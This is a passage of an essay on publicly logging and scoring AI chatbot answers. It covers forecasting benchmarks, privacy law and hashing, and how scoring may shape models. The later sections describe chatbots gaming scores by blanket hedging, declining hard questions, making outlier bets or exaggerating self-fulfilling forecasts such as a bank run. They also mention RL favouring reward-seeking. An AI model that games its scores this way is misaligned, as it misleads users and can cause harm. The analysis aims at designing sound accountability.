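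*ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that expert forecasters beat the best language model (p = 0.01). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models.

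The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A test with limited data can easily miss a real difference, so these results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters. The Institute says "likely" and notes that the margins of error overlap considerably.

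### An old human baseline

The human forecasts all date from July 2024, so the people and the newer AI systems answered different questions. The comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment, and the Institute acknowledges that it becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment also argues that the test didn't show superforecasters at their best. They had many questions and little time, mostly worked alone, and barely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment says that about eight people answered each question, while its basic service uses at least 16, who discuss their views. The company has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is fair because the AI systems' makers could keep improving them, while the superforecasters couldn't use their normal methods.

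The Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Did anyone beat the market?

An AI system can do well on market questions by copying the price. Good Judgment cites the Institute's own finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The model's forecast matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

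Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market. By this analysis, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price they had been shown. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

Before the correction, two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast, beat the market. With 527 tests, both results could easily be luck. Dominus argues that they still deserve attention because other people had singled out these entries before the analysis. But the Institute had singled out Cassi's system for its high rank on many of the same questions, so this was hardly an independent test of that system.

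The market benchmark also seems to have been slightly harder to beat than Dominus's summary implies. The scores used the market's price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price entrants saw. The newer prices had an average Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the older ones, so some of the 442 may have done as well as the price they were shown. In a separate comparison that allowed for the older price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than a forecaster who copied it.

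ForecastBench also runs some models with and without the market price. On market questions, their Brier Index was typically 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 70.9, so the models got most of their accuracy from the market and made its forecasts slightly worse.

Many chatbots can search the web, so they can find these prices too. A user may be happy with a good forecast wherever it comes from, but readers of the log can tell whether the chatbot adds anything only if the log records the market's price at the time of each forecast and whether that price was in the model's input.

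### A score that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

On 9 April 2026, ForecastBench gave the superforecasters a Brier Index of 80.3 on market questions. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, although they hadn't made a new forecast in two years.

Dominus traces the fall to the way ForecastBench converts adjusted scores into the index:

Index = 100 × (1 − √(*C* + *d*))

Here *d* is the forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and *C* is the market's average Brier score on all the questions in the pool. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003 on the questions the superforecasters answered, so their *d* was −0.0173 in both April and August. But *C* rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as the pool came to include questions on which markets had scored worse. The formula therefore gives 80.3 for April and 75.6 for August.

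The change in *C* lowers everyone's index, so it doesn't explain why Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters. The system's *d* was −0.0220, which is better than theirs and can be compared directly, without conversion. But anyone who compared the superforecasters' April figure of 80.3 with Cassi's August figure of 76.6 would have wrongly concluded that the superforecasters were ahead. A log should publish *d*, or recalculate all its old scores whenever *C* changes.

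### Metaculus

Metaculus recruits people again for each tournament it compares, so it doesn't have to rely on old human forecasts. In spring 2026, ten "Pro" forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 of the questions it also gave to AI systems, or bots. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so bots couldn't copy them. It picked a team of the ten best bots using other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the 99.

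For each yes-or-no question, Metaculus compares the teams' combined forecasts using a version of the logarithmic score:

Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

The bots' score is 100 times the natural log of their probability divided by the Pros' probability, using the probability each team gave to what actually happened. For example, the bots might give a 70% chance of a rate cut and the Pros 80%. If the bank cuts, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8) ≈ −13. If it holds, they score 100 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2) ≈ +41. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

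The bots' average was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, which means they typically gave what happened a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. The average was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the latest results (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The Pros were still ahead in those results, but the p-value was 0.935, so there is no real evidence of a difference.

Other ways of counting make the people look better. In spring, Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, though the bots' wins were often by larger margins. When Wilson ranked everyone individually in summer, Pros took the top four places. The result also depends on which bots make up the AI team. The ten best almost matched the Pros, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A provider could therefore find a true statistic to support almost any headline, which is another reason to choose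 the headline figure in advance.

Open tournaments seem more favourable to AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August, while it was still running. De Neufville works with a company that enters these tournaments, but warns that they are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

### Public archives of forecasts

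During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists built a large public archive of model forecasts called the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. It collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from many research teams in a standard format and kept them in a Git repository. Git links successive versions of files in a hash chain, so anyone with an earlier copy could detect a rewritten forecast. The Hub also included a baseline forecast of no change from the latest weekly figure, so readers could see whether more complicated models did better.

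A newer archive, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), lists probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI forecasting companies, along with the AI systems' reasoning. Readers can filter the questions by whether they have been resolved and see which ones changed after the forecasts were made. A log of AI predictions should also show such changes, because rewording a question can make a wrong forecast right even if the probability stays the same.

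### From forecasting platforms to ordinary answers

Forecasting platforms show the value of recording a prediction before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers often test AI systems on past events, but the model may have learned the outcome in training or found it in a search. For this reason, Metaculus distrusts several claims that AI matched superforecasters. A log with reliable timestamps avoids the problem by showing that the prediction was recorded before the outcome.

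Outsiders need the raw entries to find out why a score changed. Dominus could examine 423,396 forecasts and explain the fall in the human score because the Institute publishes its forecasts, scoring code and difficulty estimates. The leaderboard alone would have shown only that the score fell.

But good results on these platforms are weak evidence about the accuracy of ordinary chatbot answers. Many of the best systems are specialised forecasters that run many searches and combine several models. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. The platforms also supply clear questions and criteria for resolving them, while a chatbot user might ask "Should I fix my mortgage now?" and get a forecast buried in general advice. A better answer might depend on a *conditional* forecast, such as what will happen to rates if inflation rises. Alexander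 reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Institute tested them about a year earlier.

Most answers, such as how long a landlord has to return a deposit, also have no market price to serve as a baseline. The log's operators could create a baseline by giving the sampled questions to a fixed *reference model* and having the same judges check its claims. Suppose chatbot A gets 95% of its claims right and the reference model gets 94% right on the same questions. Chatbot B gets 92% right, but the reference model gets 86% right on B's questions. B's users probably ask harder questions, and B beats the reference model by six percentage points, compared with one for A.

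The reference model would have to answer on the same day as the chatbot, with the same access to the web, because a later search might find information that the chatbot couldn't have had. It would also need the earlier messages in the conversation, which may be private, so it might have to run on the provider's computers. The operators should compare how many claims each model makes, because otherwise a chatbot could beat the reference model by making very few claims.

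## Protecting privacy in a permanent record

Judges have to read an answer before they can score it, and people tell chatbots things they would tell few people. A permanent record also makes a privacy mistake hard to undo. If a provider publishes a user's medical question, and newspapers and universities have copied the log to detect tampering, the provider can't delete their copies.

Privacy law may require a log's operator to change or remove entries. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have companies correct false data about them and, in many circumstances, erase their data. Exceptions include data that someone needs for a legal claim.

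### Who could be harmed

Users can reveal who they are without typing their names. A woman who asks about returning to work after a miscarriage, and mentions that she teaches chemistry in a particular small town, has probably given her neighbours enough to identify her. The answer may repeat these details, so hiding only the question doesn't protect her.

A chatbot can also harm people who have never used it. Suppose it falsely tells a user that Anna Berg, a dentist, was convicted of fraud. A log that published this claim would spread it further, even if it marked the claim false. But Berg may want to sue, so she has reason to keep the evidence. The GDPR lets people in her position ask a company to lock data instead of erasing it. The provider should take the claim out of public view and lock a copy until she decides what to do.

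A public log can expose an organisation's secrets. If an employee pastes a draft merger agreement into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the logged answer may contain the price. The GDPR gives rights only to individuals, so the company has to rely on its contracts and on trade-secret law, which generally protects information only while it stays secret.

### Chats that turned up in search results

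Until the end of July 2025, people who shared a ChatGPT conversation could tick a box that let search engines find it. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such conversations in Google's results, according to The Washington Times (2025). CPO Magazine reports that the conversations weren't tied to users' identities, but that nobody appeared to have filtered out identifying details users had typed.

*OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that OpenAI removed the option after growing complaints. Search Engine Land quotes the company's explanation that people had too many chances to share things by accident, even though they had to choose a chat and then tick a box.

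Grok's users had less warning. They pressed a button to share a transcript with someone, and search engines indexed it too, seemingly without the users' knowledge. BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* reports that Google had indexed nearly 300,000, while Forbes counted more than 370,000.

A tick box is therefore weak protection. OpenAI could at least ask search engines to drop the pages, but a provider could not rely on everyone who had copied a public log to delete an entry.

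Certificate logs expose organisations in a smaller way, because each certificate names the website it is for. If a company orders one for acme-merger.example.com, anyone who reads the logs can learn about the merger before the announcement. The company can instead order a "wildcard" certificate for \*.example.com, which covers every name of that form without listing each one. The log then reveals less, but outsiders also can't tell which sites use the certificate.

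A log of AI answers could leak private information even if it hid all the text. Suppose the log shows a time and topic beside the hash of each answer, and someone sees a colleague using a chatbot at 14:02. At ChatGPT's scale, about 29,000 entries arrive every second, so the observer would learn little. A small chatbot might have only one entry for that minute, labelled "pregnancy", which would reveal what the colleague had asked about. Its log would need broader topics and less exact public times.

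### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models, and they want ChatGPT's records as evidence of what it copies. In January 2025 the magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI keep all of them, but on 13 May she ordered the company to keep all output data it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

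OpenAI normally deletes a chat within 30 days of a user's request. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the court order to keep deleted chats covered individual users, but not Enterprise and Edu customers or business customers whose contracts say that OpenAI stores none of their data.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The agreement that ended it still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

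The publishers also asked for 120 million conversations and accepted a sample of 20 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. Wang rejected this (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In its objection, OpenAI (2025) stressed that the conversations were private and cited the legal scholar Paul Ohm's work on how anonymisation fails.

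Judge Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the records. OpenAI had removed identifying details, though the law firm Anderson Kill notes that it is unclear how well this worked. A strict confidentiality order covers the sample, which excludes deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise customers' chats.

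Removing too much is also a problem. The version OpenAI delivered in December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang put at over a thousand per conversation. She called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January, and in March she ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more records, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

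In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that it kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace over a million conversations in the sample. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers argue that the replacements made the sample less representative. OpenAI accuses them of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). No ruling on the request seems to have appeared by early December. The main question, whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, was also still open in November (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

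If OpenAI had published a hash of each conversation at the time, the publishers could have checked how many were missing and which ones it had replaced, though the hashes couldn't have restored the deleted text. The case also suggests that a provider's opponents in court may obtain any text it keeps for auditors, so it should keep that text only as long as the auditors need it.

### Guessing the text behind a hash

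Suppose a provider publishes a plain hash of each claim, and one of the claims is "Anna Berg has diabetes." Her employer can't turn the hash back into text, but can guess:

1. The employer writes "Anna Berg has …" with each of 1,000 common illnesses.
2. A program hashes all 1,000 sentences with the same public formula.
3. It searches the log for each result. A match reveals that the log contains that sentence.

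At an assumed 10 million hashes a second, checking 1,000 possible sentences about one person against a logged hash takes a fraction of a second. Trying those sentences with the names of all 50,000 residents of a town makes 50 million sentences, which takes five seconds. A full answer of 170 words is much harder to guess exactly. The danger is greatest for short claims in standard wording, the kind that claim-extraction software produces.

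The defence is to mix in a secret random number, called a *salt*, before hashing. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Even if the employer guessed the right sentence, they would need about 10 billion billion years to try every salt at a trillion a second.

Each entry needs its own salt. If the provider used one salt for the whole log, it would have to reveal that salt with the first sampled answer, and outsiders could then start guessing all the other answers. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026), one person's proposal for a draft standard on public registers of the AI systems that organisations use, forbids such reuse.

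To erase an entry, the provider deletes the text and the salt but leaves the hash in the Merkle tree. The proofs for every other entry still work, and nobody can test a guess about the deleted one. Reilly warns that short values may remain guessable after erasure, but with a long random salt, this is a danger only if someone still has the salt. Users need the salt to prove what a chatbot told them, so their phones may hold copies that the provider can't delete.

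### Commitments that hide the text forever

A salted hash keeps its secret only as long as the hash function holds up. A *perfectly hiding* commitment gives away nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. One common version is:

*C* = *gᵐ* × *hʳ*

Here *m* is a number that represents the text, *r* is the secret random number, and *g* and *h* are public values in a kind of arithmetic where finding an exponent from the result is extremely hard. Suppose *h* = *gˣ* for some *x* that nobody knows. Then *C* = *gᵐ⁺ˣʳ*, and for any other text a different *r* gives the same exponent, so *C* fits every possible text equally well.

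However, anyone who learned *x* could calculate a new *r* and pass off a different text as the original. A large quantum computer could find *x*. A perfectly hiding commitment therefore protects privacy permanently but may one day stop exposing changes. The provider would have to re-secure the log before that happens.

### What the European guidelines require

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. Under the guidelines, which set out how the regulators interpret the GDPR, technical impossibility does not excuse a company from complying.

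A hash of personal data still counts as personal data, even with a salt. An unsalted hash is generally not enough protection on a public blockchain. Once a company deletes a secret salt, the hash should no longer be linkable to the original data, unless someone has leaked the salt or breaks the hash function. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is more confident about perfectly hiding commitments. After a company deletes both the original data and the secret value that opens the commitment, nobody can recover or recognise the data from what remains. Encryption is the least durable of the three, because someone may eventually break it.

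The EDPB's blockchain guidelines are not entirely consistent about hashes. Where a company needs a record of personal data on a blockchain, the EDPB prefers a keyed hash or a commitment. It later advises against recording even hashed personal data there, because the data is hard to erase or correct. On the safest reading, a company should avoid recording personal data where possible and otherwise publish only a proof that the data existed.

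The law firm Slaughter and May complains that the EDPB didn't clarify when hashing makes data anonymous, particularly after the EU's top court ruled in *EDPS v Single Resolution Board*. The court held that coded data can be personal for a company that can identify the people concerned, but not necessarily for someone who realistically can't. By that reasoning, a salted hash might be personal data for the provider but not for a university that mirrors the log. Reilly says he knows of no jurisdiction that has settled whether a duty to erase is satisfied when a commitment remains.

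The EDPB's guidelines apply only partly to a log that one company runs. They mainly concern blockchains that many parties maintain together, and they exclude blockchains "generated and controlled by and for a single entity" from part of their scope. Much of their discussion of who is responsible for what would be unnecessary, because the provider alone decides what goes into its log. If the provider also anchored the log in a public blockchain, more of the guidance could apply.

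The GDPR covers personal data in any kind of file, and the EDPB expects even a company with its own blockchain to assess whether it needs one. A provider can justify publishing hashes, since the log exists to expose later changes. Publishing users' text would be much harder to justify. The GDPR requires companies to ensure that, by default, personal data isn't made accessible to an unlimited number of people without the involvement of the person concerned. A hash-and-sample log should therefore publish a sampled answer in full only if the answer contains no personal data.

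If the log covered only people who consented, it would no longer hold a random sample of answers. The EDPB says that people must be able to refuse or withdraw consent without suffering for it, and those with sensitive questions would probably refuse most often. A law that required logging could give the provider a legal basis other than consent. The EDPB advises that a law requiring a blockchain should specify how public it may be, and it would be sensible for a law requiring an AI log to do the same.

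Correcting an entry is difficult when it accurately records a false statement, such as "On 10 March the chatbot said that Anna Berg was convicted of fraud." The EDPB accepts that a company can sometimes correct a blockchain record by adding a later one that cancels it, but in other cases the company must erase the original. In Berg's case, the provider should remove the text, because adding a correction would do little good if people could still read the claim.

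### Revealing one sentence at a time

Suppose a sampled answer reads: "Because you take lithium, ask your doctor first. Without a prescription, the usual maximum dose of ibuprofen is 1,200 mg a day." Anyone could fact-check the second sentence, but the first reveals that the user takes lithium. If the log held a single hash for the whole answer, outsiders couldn't confirm that the second sentence was part of it without also seeing the first.

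The provider can avoid this by hashing each sentence with its own salt and joining the hashes in a small Merkle tree. The public log still contains only the top hash, so it doesn't grow. To reveal the second sentence, the provider publishes its text, its salt and the hash of the first sentence. Readers can then confirm that the sentence was part of the original answer. Reilly's draft uses the same method to reveal single fields of a record.

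Hiding a sentence can also change what the rest means. For example, an ibuprofen dose that is right for most adults could mislead someone on lithium, for whom the drug can be dangerous. An auditor should therefore read the whole answer to check that the verdict on the public part is fair.

Reilly would not allow this use. His draft bars a register from holding questions or answers, even as commitments, partly because a commitment can help someone confirm a guess. This rule is reasonable for a list of AI systems, but a log of claims can't follow it and has to rely on keeping its salts secret instead.

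### What each design gives up

| Design | What the public can see | What accountability it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Claims without conversations | General claims, with users' details removed | Outsiders can't tell whether the provider extracted the claims fairly, and personal advice is missing |
| Public test questions | Complete questions and answers | There is no evidence about the answers that users received |
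| Salted commitments with later disclosure | Hashes at first, then the text of a few entries | Most errors stay hidden unless a user comes forward |
| Restricted access for auditors | The auditors' conclusions | The public can't check the auditors' work |
| Aggregate statistics | Totals and averages | Nobody outside can check a claim or recalculate the score |

Publishing claims without conversations works well for statements such as "The bank last cut rates in September", but nobody can judge "This dose is safe for you" without knowing the user's weight, illnesses and other medicines. A log that left out such advice would miss some of the most harmful mistakes. It would also have to leave out most claims about private individuals, including the one about Anna Berg.

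Auditors can read the advice in context, but each person with access is another possible source of leaks. Reilly proposes that every disclosure include a signed statement naming the recipient, so that a leaked copy can be traced. This may deter an auditor from passing on the signed file, but not from describing its contents.

Statistics can also expose people. Suppose a provider reports that three of its 12 answers about a rare disease were wrong. It then deletes the answer it gave one user and updates the count to two wrong out of 11. Anyone who knows who requested the deletion can tell that this person asked about the disease and got a wrong answer.

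*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to each published count. The noise is large enough that including or leaving out any one answer barely changes the chance of any particular result. With a fairly strict setting, under which that chance changes by at most about 10%, the noise in a count would typically be around 14. In a sample of 10,000 claims, this shifts the measured accuracy by about 0.14 percentage points. In the group of 12 answers, it would make the figure meaningless, so readers would learn nothing about rare topics. Each additional published count also weakens the protection.

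For a general chatbot, it is probably best for the provider to log a salted commitment to every answer and let auditors read the full text of a random sample. The provider would publish the sampled sentences that contain no private details, and totals with noise added for the rest. Public test questions could supplement this.

For business customers who don't let the provider store their data, the provider's software could hash each answer with a salt, give the customer the text and the salt, and keep neither. The customer could later prove what the chatbot had said, but auditors couldn't include these answers in their sample without the customer's help. The provider should publish a separate count of these answers so that it can't hide ordinary answers among them.

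### Using deletion to hide errors

A provider that has to honour deletion requests could also use privacy as an excuse to remove evidence. It could delete the text behind an embarrassing answer and claim that the user had asked for this. It could encourage unhappy users to delete their chats, or set such a short storage period that forecasts are deleted before anyone can score them. The hashes would remain in the log, but nobody could show what text they represented.

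Under the rule suggested earlier for random samples, any text that the provider can't produce counts as wrong. That would punish a provider for deleting text at a user's request, so the rule needs a limited exception for genuine deletions.

The provider should add a public entry for each deletion. Reilly's "Erasure Record" is a good model. It lists which record and fields the company erased, when, and on what grounds, but not who asked. For a log of answers, the reason could be a user's request, a request from someone named in the answer, a court order, or the end of the storage period. The provider should also publish monthly counts by reason, topic and model version, and combine small groups so that the counts don't identify anyone.

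Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 sampled answers soon after the daily draw and finds 500 wrong. The auditor keeps each verdict but not the text. If users later delete 2% of the answers regardless of whether they were right, about 10 of the 500 wrong answers should disappear. If 50 disappear, chance is not a plausible explanation.

That still wouldn't prove the provider cheated. People are more likely to ask for false statements about themselves to be removed, so wrong answers should attract more requests. But those deletions should be recorded as requests from people named in answers. If the extra deletions are all attributed to users instead, the auditor should ask to see the requests and contact some of the people who made them. The auditor can't rely on the app alone to confirm a request, because the provider usually makes the app.

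If the provider deletes text before anyone can check it, readers can still calculate how much the missing answers could change the measured accuracy. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 sampled answers are gone, and 9,215 of the remaining 9,700, or 95%, are correct. Accuracy across the full sample would then be between 92.15%, if all the missing answers were wrong, and 95.15%, if all were right. The provider should publish this range and should not substitute other answers for the missing ones, because that can hide the problem that led to the deletion.

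Quick checks would keep most of these gaps small. OpenAI usually takes up to 30 days to remove a deleted chat from its systems, which is long enough for an auditor to check a daily sample, though the provider would need a legal basis for using deleted chats this way. Forecasts take longer to resolve, but the provider can separate them from the conversation at the start. The entry "70% chance that the bank announces a lower policy rate on or before 30 June" contains nothing about the user, so the provider can delete the rest of the chat the next day and still let everyone score the forecast in July.

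## How being scored could change what models say

When the provider sees its July scores, it will want better ones in August. It can make the chatbot more accurate, or train it to give answers that score better without being more useful.

### From score to behaviour

Suppose the log shows that a chatbot's interest rate forecasts are overconfident. The provider can test several new versions and release the one that scores best. It can also use *reinforcement learning*, in which software scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more common. The judges' verdicts would serve as the scores.

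Forethought is hopeful about the effect of scoring on models, because developers can train for qualities they can measure. But training on scores also strengthens any habit that happens to score well. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework of which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Training on a log of everything people ask a chatbot could favour these strategies, because few sources of data would be more varied.

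No major assistant appears to have a scored public log, so there is probably no direct test of how such a log changes a model. The indirect evidence comes from experiments with training rewards, the mathematics of scoring rules, and research on people.

### Why many tests reward guessing

Suppose a test asks a model for the birthday of someone it knows nothing about. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and any other response earns zero, guessing earns slightly more on average than "I don't know".

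Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under such grading "I don't know" is never the best answer, however unsure the model is. They found that the vast majority of popular AI tests are graded this way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited examples and adds that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones.

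Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model how sure it must be to answer. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is one point at 50%, three at 75% and, as in the earlier example, nine at 90%. A provider could put the threshold for each topic in its standing instructions to the model.

One well-designed score may not be enough to change what models say. Kalai and colleagues warn that a model that admits uncertainty will still look worse on the main leaderboards, so a provider would have to care more about its score in the public log than about its position on those leaderboards.

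### Training for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model to state its confidence with each answer. They rewarded it with:

Reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model states 70% confidence, the average reward is 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49. In general, if an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence, the average reward is *p*², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

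The table shows the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right, in percentage points.

| Questions | Before training | Rewarded only for right answers | Rewarded for honest confidence too |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, same type as in training | 53 | 37 | 3 |
| Mathematics, same type as in training | 39 | 26 | 10 |
| Six unfamiliar sets of questions | 40 | 46 | 21 |

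The model's accuracy on the general knowledge questions was about the same with the new reward (62.1%) as with the ordinary one (63.0%). On the unfamiliar questions, rewarding only right answers made calibration worse than before training. The new reward helped but still left a large gap of 21 points, and a general chatbot constantly gets unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues also had reliable answer keys, while a log would depend on judges who make mistakes.

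The choice of score matters even more in training than in reporting. Suppose the provider replaced the Brier term with the logarithmic score, and the model's best answer had a 50% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 50% confidence would earn 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero. The wrong answer would earn more whenever the model's best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues avoid this by using a score with a limited range, such as the Brier score.

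### What accountability does to people

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on how people think when they expect to justify their judgements, and found that only some kinds of accountability help. People were most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learned before forming an opinion that they would have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. When they knew the audience's views, they tended to adopt views closer to the audience's. People who had already committed themselves to a position tended to defend it.

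A random draw from a log partly meets these conditions, because the provider knows in advance that any answer may be checked. But once judges have published thousands of verdicts, the provider can work out their views. If the judges usually reject claims that minimum wages reduce employment, the provider can train its chatbot to avoid such claims. Assigning judges with different views at random would make this harder, though it would make verdicts less consistent.

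The comparison with people is limited because a person may think harder out of embarrassment or pride, while a log can change what a model says mainly through the provider's decisions about training and release.

### Cheap ways to score well

**Hedging.** Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims. It has strong evidence for 800, of which 98% are true, and weak evidence for 200, of which 60% are true. If it adds "probably" to every claim instead of only to the 200 weaker ones, no single mistake looks serious, but readers can no longer tell which claims to trust.

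The operators can discourage this by giving each wording a probability equal to the share of claims with that wording that proved true in the previous period. If the same pattern continues, the chatbot that hedges selectively will have an average Brier score of about 0.064, and the one that always hedges will have a worse score of 0.087. This requires judges to check enough claims with each wording. Forethought would also penalise hedging that hides a commitment, but a judge who applied this too strictly would push chatbots back towards false certainty.

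**Refusing to predict.** Suppose a chatbot has a 97% chance of being right on each of 700 questions and a 60% chance on each of another 300. If it answers them all, about 86% of its answers will be right. If it declines the 300 harder ones, its accuracy rises to 97%, but users lose about 180 correct answers along with 120 wrong ones.

For yes-or-no predictions, the operators could score a refusal as a forecast of 50%, which always scores 0.25. An honest forecast based on good probability estimates can't do worse than that on average, so refusing would give no advantage. However, this could push a chatbot to make predictions it shouldn't, such as whether someone's neighbour will commit a crime. The operators could exempt such questions, but the provider would then have a reason to claim the exemption for questions that don't qualify.

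Scoring could push chatbots towards safe, dull claims. A user who asks for the maximum dose of ibuprofen might be told that ibuprofen is a common painkiller and that a pharmacist can advise on doses. Both claims are true but don't answer the question. Comparing the chatbot with a reference model removes credit for easy claims but doesn't penalise the missing answer.

Judges therefore need to mark whether each sampled answer gave the user what they asked for. This is partly a matter of opinion, so people should do at least some of the marking. If each answer takes five minutes and reviewers earn $50 an hour, reviewing 10,000 answers would cost about $42,000, compared with $100 for automated checks of 10,000 claims.

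**Copying a consensus.** Subtracting the market's score from the chatbot's, as ForecastBench does, removes the credit for repeating a market price. The chatbot still gets its best expected score by reporting its true forecast, because that forecast doesn't change the market's score.

A contest with one winner can undo this. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, nine chatbots say 70%, and a tenth says 100%. The tenth has the worst expected Brier score, 0.30 against 0.21, but it has a 70% chance of beating all the others on that question. This advantage disappears over hundreds of questions, so the operators should wait for enough results and publish margins of error with the scores, even though announcing a winner would attract more readers.

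They could also hide market prices from the chatbot to see what it can work out alone. But users would then get worse forecasts, so this is better suited to fixed test questions.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Suppose a popular chatbot predicts whether a music festival will sell out. If it announces a high chance, people hurry to buy tickets, which makes a sell-out more likely. If the chatbot announces a probability *p*, the true chance is:

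0.2 + 0.7*p*

The only forecast that matches the true chance after its own announcement is the one where *p* = 0.2 + 0.7*p*. This gives *p* = 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 67%. But that forecast doesn't earn the best score:

| Announced probability | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.25 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.22 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

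Announcing 100% cuts the chatbot's expected score by more than half and raises the chance of a sell-out from 67% to 90%, so its exaggerated forecast will usually appear to have been right. Even announcing 0% gives it a better expected score than the honest forecast.

The Brier score normally rewards honest forecasts, but only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules relies on this assumption, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. Forecasts that influence what they predict are called *performative*, a term that Perdomo and colleagues brought into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

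Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the festival example is typical. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring performative forecast is almost never exactly honest. They simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes and found that the best-scoring forecasts often had errors above 5–10%.

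Their example of a bank run is more worrying. A newspaper's AI predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money, and readers act on the prediction. In the example's formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance of a run. All three are honest, but they lead to very different results for the bank. The 10% and 90% forecasts also have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the calmer outcome. The AI would get its best expected score, 0.054, by announcing 100%, which would raise the chance of a run to about 95%.

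The error is small if the forecast has little influence on the outcome. For yes-or-no questions, their results imply that the best-scoring forecast will be wrong by at most five percentage points if raising the announced probability by ten points moves the true chance by at most one point. One private answer about a national election has almost no influence, but the same answer given to millions of people, or a public forecast about a small bank, could have much more.

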